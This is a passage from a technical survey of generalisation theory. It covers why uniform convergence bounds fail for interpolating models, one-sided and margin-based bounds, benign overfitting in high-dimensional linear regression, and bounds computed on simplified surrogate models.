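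A data-dependent set could avoid the problem by leaving out the models that fail on the observed sample. A limit on the norm of the weights can't do this in the linear example, because the classifier trained on the flipped sample has weights $(w_1, -w_2)$, which have the same norm as $(w_1, w_2)$. Locus Lab makes a similar point about existing data-dependent bounds for deep networks. These bounds limit quantities such as how sharply the network's output changes around the training points, and such limits don't exclude the bad models either.

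Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative. In the linear example, stability works if we average over the data, since replacing one training example changes whether the classifier is right on a new example with probability at most about 0.008%. The uniform stability coefficient for the misclassification loss is 1, however, because for some samples and some new examples, replacing a single training example changes whether the prediction is right. An averaged stability bound would be small enough, but proving one for a deep network would require showing that its predictions on typical new examples hardly depend on any single training example.

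## One-sided bounds and near-maximal margins

In each of Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexamples, the model that breaks the bound has almost no test error and does badly only on one unlucky sample. Such a model doesn't break a one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error. That limit is what someone who has trained a model to zero training error wants to know.

A one-sided bound is also enough to show that training finds nearly the best model in a set (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*). The trained model's test error exceeds its training error by at most the bound. If training minimises the training error, the trained model's training error is no higher than the best model's. The best model does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its training error exceeds its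 test error.

### The one-sided bound that always exists

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, observe that Nagarajan and Kolter's approach cannot rule out one-sided bounds. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, training returns a model with a test error of at most $\epsilon$. We can count only the samples on which this happens as typical. Every model in the output set $H_\delta$ then has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, and no training error is below zero, so

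$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)-\hat L_S(h)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } h\in H_\delta \text{ and every sample } S.$$

In the linear example with many noise coordinates, this one-sided bound is about 0.004%, while the two-sided bound over the output set is close to 1.

The small bound does not prove that the classifier generalises, because we used its low test error to choose the set. Zhou and colleagues call the question of whether to derive generalisation from uniform convergence or the reverse "essentially one of viewpoint". The two-sided $\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}}$ is a lower limit on every two-sided bound over a fixed set, so a large value shows that all such bounds are large. The one-sided counterpart is small whenever the algorithm generalises, but a small lower limit does not show whether anyone can prove a small bound.

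To prove generalisation this way, one must describe the set without using the test error and then bound the one-sided gap. The usual tools bound the gap in both directions at once. The Rademacher bound is one-sided in form, but reversing all the random signs leaves its complexity term unchanged, so the same term also bounds the gap in the other direction. In the linear example, the output set can fit any labels on its training inputs, so its complexity is close to the maximum even though the classifiers generalise.

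Uniform convergence over a ball of weight vectors can fail too. Zhou and colleagues studied a noisy linear regression problem in which the smallest-norm exact fit approaches the lowest possible test error as the sample grows. They proved that the largest two-sided gap between training and test error, over the smallest origin-centred ball containing this fit, grows without limit. They expected the same of the one-sided gap, which Ebtekar and colleagues proved in 2026 for problems in which at least one feature carries signal.

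### Why PAC-Bayes bounds inherit the two-sided failure

The PAC-Bayes bound is one-sided, but theorists derive it from a two-sided inequality. Let a distribution $Q$ over models have average training error $a$ and average test error $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The left side is zero when $a=b$ and grows as $a$ moves away from $b$ in either direction.

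Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their result to PAC-Bayes bounds. In the linear example, let $Q$ be the trained classifier with a little noise in its weights. On the sample with negated noise coordinates, $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is close to 0. If $a=1$ and $b=0.01$, the left side is $\ln 100\approx4.6$, so the right side must be at least 4.6 if the inequality holds on that sample. The right side is the same for every sample of size $n$, so it is just as large on the original training sample, where the guarantee is vacuous.

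More noise in the weights could stop $Q$ from failing on the negated sample, but the bound would then describe a predictor that behaves differently from the trained classifier. Theorists have two standard ways to convert a bound on $Q$ into a bound on the classifier:

- They can add the amounts by which the noise changes the two errors. This is the conversion with the lower limit of 0.22, or more exactly $e^{-3/2}-\epsilon$, on its largest value over typical samples. If the noise changes the errors little, the relative entropy is large, and otherwise the added terms are large.
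- They can allow only noise that is too small to move a score by more than half the margin, as Neyshabur and colleagues did for their spectral-norm bound. The lower limit is then about $1-3.5\epsilon$, or 0.97 for a test error of 1%.

Both results need $\delta$ below 1/12. The limit of 0.22 depends on taking the largest value over typical samples. On the original training sample alone, we could centre $Q$ on a classifier without the noise weights, and every term would be small. But one of those terms is the difference between the two classifiers' test errors, which we would still have to prove is small. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that no strictly one-sided conversion exists.

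### One set for two opposite tasks

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues prove in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) that one-sided bounds can fail when the same set of models must be used for a whole class of distributions. They assume the theorist knows the general form of the data but not the exact distribution. For every distribution in the class, the set must contain the trained model with probability at least 3/4, and the one-sided bound must hold over the set with probability at least 3/4.

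This requirement excludes the trivial bound, because a set of models with low test error under one distribution can leave out the models that training returns under another. The requirement is reasonable, since anyone who knew the distribution exactly would not need to train a model. It is also much weaker than the classical requirement that a bound hold for all distributions, and the proof needs it to hold for only two.

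In their linear setting, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the input is $y\mu+\xi$. The signal direction $\mu$ is an unknown vector of length 1. The noise $\xi$ is uniform on a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$, perpendicular to $\mu$. The results depend on the ratio

$$\kappa=\frac{n}{d\sigma^2}.$$

Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has nearly the same form. A training example's score has one part from the signal and one from the example's own noise, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the first to the second. In the linear example the two parts were 4 and 32, so $\kappa=1/8$.

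The proof reverses the signal, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's proof reverses the noise. It replaces each training input $y\mu+\xi$ with $-y\mu+\xi$ and keeps the label. The new sample is typical of the opposite task, whose signal direction is $-\mu$, so the set must usually contain the classifier trained on this sample. That classifier does well on the opposite task, so it misclassifies almost every new example from the original task. But it has memorised the same noise with the same labels, so its scores on the original training examples are about $-4+32=28$ and its training error is 0. The one-sided gap is therefore close to 1.

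The argument can fail if the set does not contain this classifier, the bound does not hold on the original sample, or the reversed sample is atypical. These events have total probability at most $\tfrac14+\tfrac14+3e^{-n}$, so the argument works on nearly half of all samples. It requires $d$ to be large enough relative to $n$, and $\kappa<1$, since otherwise the memorised noise cannot outweigh the reversed signal. In the appendix, the proof of the linear case reverses the noise, so it covers only two-sided bounds. The proof for margin bounds reverses the signal, so it also gives the one-sided result.

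### Classifiers close to the maximum margin

Glasgow and colleagues also prove that some of these classifiers generalise. In this subsection, a classifier's margin is its lowest score on any training example divided by the length of its weight vector. The table compares three classifiers for the linear example with 1,000 training examples and 1,000,000 noise coordinates.

| Classifier | Score on a training example | Score on a new example | Share of the maximum margin | Test error |
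|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 4 + 32 = 36 | 4 ± 1 | 100% | 0.004% |
| Memorised noise only | 32 | 0 ± 1 | 94% | 50% |
| Maximum margin on the reversed-signal sample | −4 + 32 = 28 | −4 ± 1 | 78% | 99.996% |

To see why a nearly maximal margin guarantees a low test error, take a weight vector of length 1. Let $\alpha$ be its component along $\mu$ and $\beta$ the length of the rest, so that $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$. The signal adds $\alpha$ to the score of every training example. The training examples' noise vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so the rest of the weight vector cannot add more than about $\beta/\sqrt\kappa$ to all of the scores at once. The margin is therefore at most about

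$$\alpha+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt\kappa}\le\sqrt{1+\frac1\kappa},$$

and the maximum requires $\alpha/\beta=\sqrt\kappa$. For $\kappa=1/8$, the maximum is 3, and the best weight vector lies about 19.5° away from pure memorisation.

A vector with 99% of the maximum margin must lie within about 8.1° of the best mixture of signal and noise, because the cosine of 8.1° is 0.99. It is therefore at least 11.4° away from pure memorisation, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.2. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the test error is at most about 1.2%.

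Glasgow and colleagues' theorem requires $\kappa$ to lie between two fixed positive constants and $d$ to be at least a constant times $n$. With probability at least $1-3e^{-n}$, every classifier within a small constant fraction of the maximum margin then has a test error of at most

$$e^{-\kappa/(36\sigma^2)}+e^{-n/8}.$$

The constant 36 is loose. For the example in the table, the first term is about 0.65, although the actual error is almost zero. The theorem covers all classifiers with near-maximal margin, so it is a guarantee over a data-dependent set. The counterexample does not apply because the classifier in the last row has only 78% of the maximum margin on the original sample.

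Classical margin bounds cannot distinguish the classifier in the first row from the one in the last. They bound the generalisation gap by $G/\gamma^p$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, $p$ is usually 1 or 2, and $G$ does not depend on the classifier. The last classifier has margin $0.78\,\gamma_{\max}$, where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the maximum margin, and a gap of about 1, so $G$ must be at least about $(0.78\,\gamma_{\max})^p$. The bound for the maximum-margin classifier is then at least about 0.78 for $p=1$ and 0.6 for $p=2$. These values increase as $\kappa$ shrinks, because the factor 0.78 is $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$, which approaches 1. At $\kappa=1/3$ the factor is one half, so a classifier with half the maximum margin can be wrong on almost every new example. The argument is weaker for large $p$, since $0.78^{20}$ is below 0.01.

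The best classifier therefore contains both a memorised part and a general signal part. The memorised part supplies most of the margin on the training examples but has little effect on new ones, while the signal part contributes equally to both. Weight decay does not necessarily remove the memorised part. With a weak penalty, training with the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin solution, which contains both parts. For $\kappa<1$, memorised noise also reaches a given margin with smaller weights than the signal does, so weight decay favours it. Nagarajan and Kolter had left open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with weight decay, and in this setting a weak penalty is not enough to make it work.

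### A quadratic task for a two-layer network

Glasgow and colleagues proved similar results for a task that no linear classifier can solve. The signal is one of four vectors, $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular. The label is $+1$ for $\pm\mu_1$ and $-1$ for $\pm\mu_2$. The input again contains high-dimensional noise. The model is a two-layer network with fixed output weights and the activation $\max(0,z)^h$, where $h$ lies between 1 and 2.

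Near-maximal margins guarantee a low test error when $\kappa$ is above a threshold that simplifies to $2^{1+2/h}-4$, provided that $\sigma$ is small and $d$ is at least a constant times $n$. The threshold comes from comparing two ways a hidden unit can respond to the two positive clusters. The unit can memorise noise from both clusters, but then it doesn't use the signal, because a weight along $\mu_1$ that helps one cluster hurts the other. It can also specialise in one cluster and combine signal with memorised noise. Above the threshold, specialising gives the larger total activation. Below it, some network with a nearly maximal margin has a test error of exactly 1/2.

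In a specialised unit, memorised noise contributes more than the signal when $\kappa$ is below 4. One-sided uniform convergence then fails by the same argument as before, with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ swapped to create the opposite task. For $h=1.5$, the thresholds are about 1.04 and 4, and when $\kappa$ lies between them, near-maximal networks generalise but uniform convergence bounds are vacuous. For the ordinary ReLU, $h=1$, both thresholds equal 4, so no such range exists. The result on margin bounds is also weaker here, because it assumes that the set contains all near-maximal networks, not only those the algorithm returns.

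### Whether training reaches the maximum margin

Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier in the linear case, but for networks theorists have proved convergence only to stationary points of the margin problem, whose margins need not be close to the maximum. Glasgow and colleagues leave open whether the networks that gradient descent finds on the quadratic task generalise when their margins fall short of the maximum.

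In the linear case, a weaker condition is enough. If the weight vector is a combination of the training inputs, as it is after gradient descent started from zero, a large average margin guarantees a low test error. Any such vector that memorises the noise with the correct labels also contains the signal, because each training input contains both. The classifier in the last row of the table has the right noise with the wrong signal, so it is not a combination of the original training inputs, and gradient descent cannot return it on that sample.

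Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, proved that gradient descent comes within a constant factor of the maximum margin when it trains the hidden layer of a two-layer leaky ReLU network with the hinge loss. Leaky ReLUs have a small positive slope for negative inputs, and the hinge loss ignores an example once its margin reaches 1. Of the $n$ training labels, $k$ were wrong, and the signal made up a share $\gamma$ of each input's squared length. Their proof needs an input dimension of only a constant times $n$, whereas earlier proofs for such networks needed at least order $n^2\log n$.

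The network fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Its test error was still low if $\gamma$ was at least of order $1/k$, but at least 1/8 if $\gamma$ was at most of order $1/d$. The low test error is consistent with the failures at 78% or half of the maximum margin. In this task $\kappa$ is about $\gamma n$, so the condition for low test error makes $\kappa$ at least of order $n/k$. If few labels are wrong, $\kappa$ is far above 1, and the signal alone gives a larger margin than memorised noise can.

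## Linear models that fit noisy data exactly

Classifiers with near-maximal margins generalise even where bounds over fixed sets of models fail. Linear regression with noisy labels allows a more exact comparison because there is a formula for the trained model. Theorists can calculate the largest gap between training and test error in each of several sets of models and compare it with the trained model's actual gap.

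In this section, training and test error are average squared errors. The label is a linear function of the input plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so no model can have a test error below $\sigma^2$. A model with more features than training examples can still reach a training error of 0 by fitting the noise. This is called benign overfitting if the model's test error is still close to $\sigma^2$. A training method is consistent if its test error approaches $\sigma^2$ as the sample grows.

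Proving consistency requires an unusually precise bound. The generalisation gap of a consistent interpolator approaches $\sigma^2$, so a bound that is twice the true gap shows only that the test error is at most about $2\sigma^2$, however much data there is.

### The minimum-norm interpolator

The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest weight vector that fits every label. If the rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ is the list of labels, it equals

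$$\hat w = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y.$$

Like SGD, gradient descent from zero finds this vector because its weights are always a combination of the training inputs. Any other exact fit is $\hat w + v$, where $v$ gives a score of 0 on every training input. This makes $v$ perpendicular to $\hat w$, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the other fit is $\|\hat w\|^2+\|v\|^2$.

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) proves that if each example's loss is zero at exactly one prediction, and training starts from zero weights and drives the loss to zero, the result is the minimum-norm interpolator. Under these conditions, for example, the absolute error and the squared error give the same model.

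### A regression problem with junk features

Zhou and colleagues (2020) studied a problem with two kinds of Gaussian features. A fixed number $d_S$ of signal features, each with variance 1, determine the label through weights $w^*$. A much larger number $d_J$ of junk features, each with variance $\lambda/d_J$, do not affect the label. The paper's results are for the limit in which $d_J$ goes to infinity for each sample size $n$, and then $n$ grows, with $\lambda$ growing more slowly than $n$.

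Each example's list of junk features is a vector with a squared length of about $\lambda$, and the junk vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. A model can therefore use its junk weights to correct its prediction on one training example without affecting the others. Suppose the signal weights $w_S$ leave an error $r_i$ on example $i$. The shortest junk weights that remove all these errors have a squared length of $\sum_i r_i^2/\lambda$, so the minimum-norm interpolator minimises

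$$\|w_S\|^2 + \frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2.$$

Multiplying by $\lambda$ turns this into ridge regression on the signal features, which minimises the squared error plus $\lambda\|w_S\|^2$. Ridge regression is consistent if $\lambda/n$ goes to zero. The junk weights barely affect predictions on new examples, whose junk vectors are almost perpendicular to those of the training examples. The variance of the junk features has to scale as $1/d_J$, because with a larger variance the model would use junk features to fit the signal as well.

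For example, suppose we have 10,000 training points, 10 signal features, 100 million junk features, $\lambda=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\|w^*\|=1$. The minimum-norm interpolator has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 1.001. Its squared length is about 101, and fitting the noise accounts for $\sigma^2n/\lambda = 100$ of that.

### Why fixed sets fail

The smallest ball around zero that contains this interpolator has a radius of about 10. The ball's Rademacher complexity is close to $\sigma$ and does not shrink as the sample grows. The standard argument also multiplies this complexity by the slope of the loss. For squared error, the slope increases with the error, so the resulting bound goes to infinity.

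A more careful argument would not help, because the actual largest gap in the ball grows at least as fast as $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. The gap is this large for models that fit chance correlations in the sample. In the example, take a model whose weights differ from the true ones by a vector of length 9, split equally between one signal feature and the combination of junk features that happens to correlate most with it in the training sample. The junk part can cancel a tenth of the prediction error from the signal part on the training examples but almost none on new examples, so the training error is about 34 and the test error about 42.

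This model is very different from the interpolator, and the output set contains only models that training returns. Even so, Zhou and colleagues proved that any two-sided bound over the output set is at least $3\sigma^2$ in the limit. The proof flips the sign of the features that carry no signal, as in the Nagarajan–Kolter classification example, and here this works for any $\delta<1/2$.

Training on the flipped sample gives a model with the same signal weights and the opposite junk weights, and its test error is also near $\sigma^2$. On an original training example where the signal weights leave an error of $r_i$, the junk weights add another $r_i$ instead of cancelling it, so the total error is $2r_i$. The average of $r_i^2$ is about $\sigma^2$, so the model's mean squared error on the original sample is about $4\sigma^2$, which is about $3\sigma^2$ more than its test error.

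The result covers every consistent interpolation method whose signal weights stay the same when all the junk features change sign. A bound of $3\sigma^2$ can still be informative if the signal accounts for most of the variation in the labels, but it cannot show consistency. One workaround is to bound a denoised surrogate for the trained model. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the trained model and changed the set of models the bound covers.

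### Keeping only the interpolators

They counted only the models in the ball that have zero training error. For a ball whose radius is $\alpha$ times the length of $\hat w$, with $\alpha\ge1$, the largest gap then has an exact limit:

$$\sup_{\|w\|\le\alpha\|\hat w\|,\ \hat L_S(w)=0}\big[L_{\mathcal D}(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big]\ \to\ \alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

When $\alpha=1$, the set contains only the minimum-norm interpolator, which is consistent because its test error tends to $\sigma^2$. If training returns an interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum, then $\alpha=1.1$ and the test error is at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit.

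We can check this number with the example. Every interpolator is $\hat w+v$, with $v$ perpendicular to $\hat w$. If the interpolator is at most 1.1 times as long as $\hat w$, the squared length of $v$ is at most $1.21-1=0.21$ times that of $\hat w$, or about 21. Since $v$ gives a score of 0 on every training input, its junk weights must cancel any weight $s$ that it puts on a signal feature, on all 10,000 examples. Those junk weights have a squared length of about $s^2n/\lambda=100s^2$. So $s^2$ is at most about $21/100=0.21$, and $v$ can add at most this much to the test error.

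The limit on length is essential because a longer $v$ can add any amount of test error. Zero training error is also essential because the ball also contains the model with a test error of 42. An interpolator whose length exceeds the minimum by a fixed amount is still consistent. In the example, an interpolator that is longer by 1 has at most about 0.21 extra test error, and this bound falls to about 0.02 with a million examples and the same $\lambda$.

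There must also be far more features than examples for the test error to be close to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With $p$ Gaussian features and $n$ examples, even the interpolator with the lowest test error, which nobody could find without knowing the distribution, has an average test error of $\frac{p-1}{p-1-n}\sigma^2$. This is about $2\sigma^2$ when there are twice as many features as examples.

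Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators*, studied interpolators in linear classification, meaning the linear classifiers that fit a sample exactly. They used two Gaussian data models with few examples relative to the dimension. All but an exponentially small share of the interpolators have nearly the same test error. In numerical comparisons over a wide range of settings, that error was higher than the error of the classifier that gradient descent finds. An earlier paper claimed that good interpolators are abundant, but Chen and El Alaoui point out that its analysis holds only when the distance between the classes grows with the dimension.

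### A familiar form of uniform convergence

Uniform convergence restricted to models with zero training error dates from the early days of learning theory, even though the set of such models changes with the sample. Vladimir Vapnik's 1982 book contains this restriction, and Leslie Valiant used it in 1984 to prove the first guarantees of what became PAC learning.

The classical argument for a finite set $H$ of classifiers is short. A classifier with a test error above $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent examples all right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ with zero training error satisfies

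$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers, 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.00017, more than 50 times smaller than the bound of 0.009 that covers classifiers with any training error. The theorem needs no extra term for the dependence on the sample because the set $H$ is fixed and the proof bounds the probability that any member has both zero training error and a large test error.

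### General Gaussian regression

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that interpolators of length at most $B$ generally have a test error of at most about $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. Their theorem covers any closed and bounded set $K$ of weight vectors, not just balls. It measures the set by its Gaussian width,

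$$W(K)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sup_{w\in K}|w\cdot x|\Big],$$

the largest score that any member of $K$ gives to a random input, averaged over inputs. Up to smaller terms, with high probability every interpolator in $K$ satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le(1+\beta)\,\frac{W(K)^2}{n}.$$

The proof uses the Gaussian minimax theorem, which Yehoram Gordon proved in 1985. Finding the interpolator with the highest test error is an optimisation problem that involves the whole random matrix of training inputs. Gordon's theorem lets us replace the matrix with two random vectors. In the simpler problem, a weight vector can fit all the labels only if its test error is at most $(x\cdot(w-w^*))^2/n$, where $x$ is a single Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the inputs. The width limits how large this bound can be.

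For a ball of radius $B$, the width is $B$ times the average length of an input, which gives the conjectured bound. In the junk-features example, $B^2$ is about 101 and the average squared length of an input is 110, so the bound is 1.11. Koehler and colleagues tighten this bound by treating a few high-variance directions separately. Setting aside the 10 signal features lowers the average squared length to 100 and the bound to 1.01.

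The correction $\beta$ accounts for this. It equals $C\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}+\sqrt{k/n}\big)$, where $k$ is the number of directions set aside and the proof gives $C\le66$. With $k=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=66$, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 104,000 examples, and $\beta$ falls to 0.1 only at about 10 million. The theorem therefore gives the right limit, but its guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes.

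Koehler and colleagues also bound the length of the minimum-norm interpolator. Together, the two results show that it is consistent under three conditions:

- The number of directions set aside is small compared with $n$.
- The remaining directions have a total variance $V$ for which $\|w^*\|\sqrt{V/n}$ goes to zero, so that the true weights are short enough.
- The remaining variance is spread over many more than $n$ directions.

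Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler had proved consistency under nearly the same conditions in 2020 by analysing the formula for $\hat w$ directly. The uniform convergence proof also covers other interpolators of similar length, and other ways of measuring length. Koehler and colleagues proved consistency for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights in a junk-features problem, but the logarithm of the number of features has to grow faster than $n$.

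### Models that almost fit the data

Training often stops before the error reaches zero, so a bound that holds only for interpolators often does not apply. A bound with an optimistic rate holds for all training errors simultaneously and gets smaller as the training error falls. Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari proved a general bound of this kind in 2010, but it includes a factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$, which exceeds 100 million for 10,000 examples.

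Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, reduced this factor to 1 for linear regression with Gaussian data. Up to smaller terms, with high probability every $w$ in a set with Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ satisfies

$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)\le\Big(\sqrt{\hat L_S(w)}+\mathfrak R\Big)^2.$$

For linear models with Gaussian inputs, $\mathfrak R$ is the Gaussian width divided by $\sqrt n$, so setting the training error to zero gives the bound for interpolators. The bound uses square roots of the errors because the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, which changes by at most 1 when the prediction changes by 1.

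The bound explains why a model's test error can depend little on how much of the noise it fits. Suppose a model in the junk-features problem has the right signal weights and fits half of each example's noise. Its training error is $\sigma^2/4$. Its junk weights are half as long as the interpolator's, so the complexity is about $\sigma/2$, and the bound is $(\sigma/2+\sigma/2)^2=\sigma^2$. Fitting all or none of the noise gives the same bound. In a simulation of ridge regression with 600 examples and about 12,000 features, the test error was roughly flat once the weights were longer than $w^*$, and the bound stayed close to the test error throughout.

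The bound also works when there are fewer features than examples and no model fits the data exactly. With half as many features as examples, ordinary least squares has a training error of about $\sigma^2/2$ and a test error of about $2\sigma^2$, and the theory gives both values in the limit. But the bound's error term shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, whereas the test error fluctuates by order $n^{-1/2}$. Zhou and colleagues showed that no analysis that uses only the size of the training error can give a faster rate, because other models with almost the same training error converge more slowly.

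### Exact rates in a random-feature model

*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) makes the same comparison for a model closer to a neural network. The model is a two-layer network whose random first-layer weights stay fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The labels are a linear function of the input, with or without noise. The number of features, the number of examples and the input dimension $d$ all grow in proportion.

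Yang and colleagues derived exact limits for three quantities: the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator, the largest gap in a slightly larger ball, and the largest test error among the interpolators in that ball. The table shows how each changes with $\psi=n/d$ when $\psi$ is large and the network is very wide. With noisy labels, the last three rows give the amount by which each quantity exceeds the noise variance.

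| Quantity | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the minimum-norm interpolator | constant | $\psi$ |
| Largest gap in the ball | $\psi^{-1/2}$ | $\psi^{1/2}$ |
| Largest test error among interpolators in the ball | $\psi^{-1}$ | constant |
| Test error of the minimum-norm interpolator | $\psi^{-2}$ | $\psi^{-1}$ |

Without noise, ten times as much data cuts the actual test error by a factor of 100, the interpolator bound by 10 and the ordinary bound by about 3. With noise, the same increase in data raises the ordinary bound by a factor of about 3, and the interpolator bound stops improving although the actual error keeps approaching its minimum. As the network gets wider, all three quantities fall at the same rate, so both bounds correctly predict that more features reduce the test error.

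The constant in the noisy column does not show that interpolator bounds fail in this model. The plots use a ball whose squared radius is 1.5 times the squared length of the shortest interpolator. In the junk-features problem, a ball of that size would give $1.5\sigma^2$, which also exceeds the minimum by a constant. Koehler and colleagues point out that the difference might vanish as the ball shrinks towards the shortest interpolator. The rates come from lines that Yang and colleagues fitted to numerical values of their formulas, and their main theorem assumes some properties of random matrices that they did not prove.

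### Beyond linear labels and Gaussian inputs

Later work relaxed the assumptions about labels and losses more than those about inputs. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) allows labels, including class labels, that depend arbitrarily on a few directions of the input. It splits the input into a low-dimensional part that affects the label and a remainder that does not. Its bound on a smoothed version of the test loss, called the Moreau envelope, uses a dimension count for the first part and the length of the weight vector for the second.

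Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, proved an optimistic rate for every loss whose square root has a limited slope. The result covers phase retrieval, where the data give the size of $w\cdot x$ but not its sign. It also covers regression with a single ReLU unit, where interpolation is consistent for an unusual loss. This loss is the squared error when the label is positive, but penalises only positive scores when the label is zero, since the ReLU turns negative scores into zero.

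Both papers by Zhou and colleagues (2021 and 2023) use Gordon's theorem and therefore assume Gaussian inputs. Many other papers have proved that, in the limit, particular models with non-Gaussian inputs have the same errors as a Gaussian model with the same covariance. The 2023 paper shows that this equivalence does not always hold. Koehler and colleagues expect a version of their bound to hold for other inputs but do not prove it.

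Benign overfitting can fail outside the Gaussian linear setting. Shamir studied inputs with a few arbitrary features and a high-dimensional junk vector whose norm can vary between examples. Fitting the same error takes larger weights when the junk vector has a smaller norm. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore gives each example influence in proportion to $1/\|x_J\|^2$, where $x_J$ is its junk vector.

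If the label is a linear function of the features plus independent noise, this weighting does no harm in the limit. Otherwise it generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose the only signal feature is a constant, half the examples have junk vectors of squared length 1 and an average label of 0, and the other half have squared length 3 and an average label of 1. The best constant prediction is 0.5. The weights are 1 and 1/3, so the interpolator's prediction approaches 0.25 however much data there is. High-dimensional Gaussian junk vectors avoid this problem because they all have nearly the same length. Shamir found that the weighting does less harm in classification, because a weighted average can shift the scores without changing which class gets the higher one.

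### Bounds computed from the fitted model

All these results show that a small set of models with a small worst error exists for a known type of data. Someone who has only a trained model might want a formula that computes a guarantee from it. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, proved that such formulas must sometimes be very loose. Their result covers bounds on the excess test error (the test error minus the lowest possible) that depend only on the fitted model, the sample size and the confidence level. The bounds must hold for every distribution in a broad class, and they must not get worse by more than a constant factor when the sample grows to at most twice its size.

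For every such bound, there are Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess error of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound is above a constant at least half the time. This holds for most sample sizes. The result applies however the bound was derived, so it is not limited to uniform convergence. It also concerns guarantees of good performance, whereas in the Nagarajan–Kolter proof a good model performs badly on one sample.

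The proof compares two data distributions that lead to the same fitted models. Under the first, the inputs are Gaussian and no input occurs twice. Under the second, every training and test example takes its input from a fixed list of $2n$ Gaussian draws, with fresh label noise each time. About $1.39n$ training examples from the second distribution include about $n$ different inputs, half the list. If an input occurs several times, the minimum-norm method fits the average of its labels. With the label noise adjusted for this averaging, $n$ examples from the first distribution give fitted models with the same distribution as those from the second.

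The two distributions have very different test errors. Under the list distribution, about 35% of new examples use an input that occurred exactly once in training. On these examples, the model reproduces the noisy training label and the new label has its own independent noise, so the expected squared error is twice the noise variance. The best predictor's error equals the noise variance. The excess error is therefore at least about 0.35 times the noise variance, and a valid bound must be at least that large. The Gaussian distribution gives the same fitted models with a somewhat smaller sample, so the bound must also stay above a constant there.

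Koehler and colleagues reply that their bound uses information that these formulas omit, above all the training error. The training error is zero under the Gaussian distribution but stays above zero under the list distribution, where the same input often occurs with different labels and no model can fit them all. Their theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it does not cover the list distribution.

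## Bounds on a simplified version of the trained model

Uniform convergence can fail for a trained model but still work for a simpler model that behaves much like it. In the linear Nagarajan–Kolter example, every two-sided bound over a fixed set is useless for the trained classifier, but a classifier without the noise weights has a small bound. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) develops this idea into a general method, which bounds the generalisation gap of a simplified model, the surrogate, and accounts separately for how it differs from the trained model.

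### Splitting the gap into three parts

Let $Q$ be a surrogate, which may be randomised and may depend on the training sample. Adding and subtracting its two errors gives

$$L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)-\hat L_S(h_S)=\big[L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)-L_{\mathcal D}(Q)\big]+\big[L_{\mathcal D}(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\big[\hat L_S(Q)-\hat L_S(h_S)\big].$$

The brackets contain, from left to right, the difference in test error between the trained model and the surrogate, the surrogate's generalisation gap, and the difference in training error. Negrea and colleagues use uniform convergence only for the middle bracket, where they prove that the surrogate belongs to a fixed set with a small two-sided bound.

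The equation holds for any $Q$, so its usefulness depends on the choice of $Q$. If $Q$ is the trained model itself, bounding the middle bracket is the original problem. If $Q$ is a random draw from the models that training returns on other samples, the gap of $Q$ and the difference in test error are both zero on average, so the difference in training error accounts for the whole gap on average. A useful surrogate lies between these extremes.

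### Regression with the label noise removed

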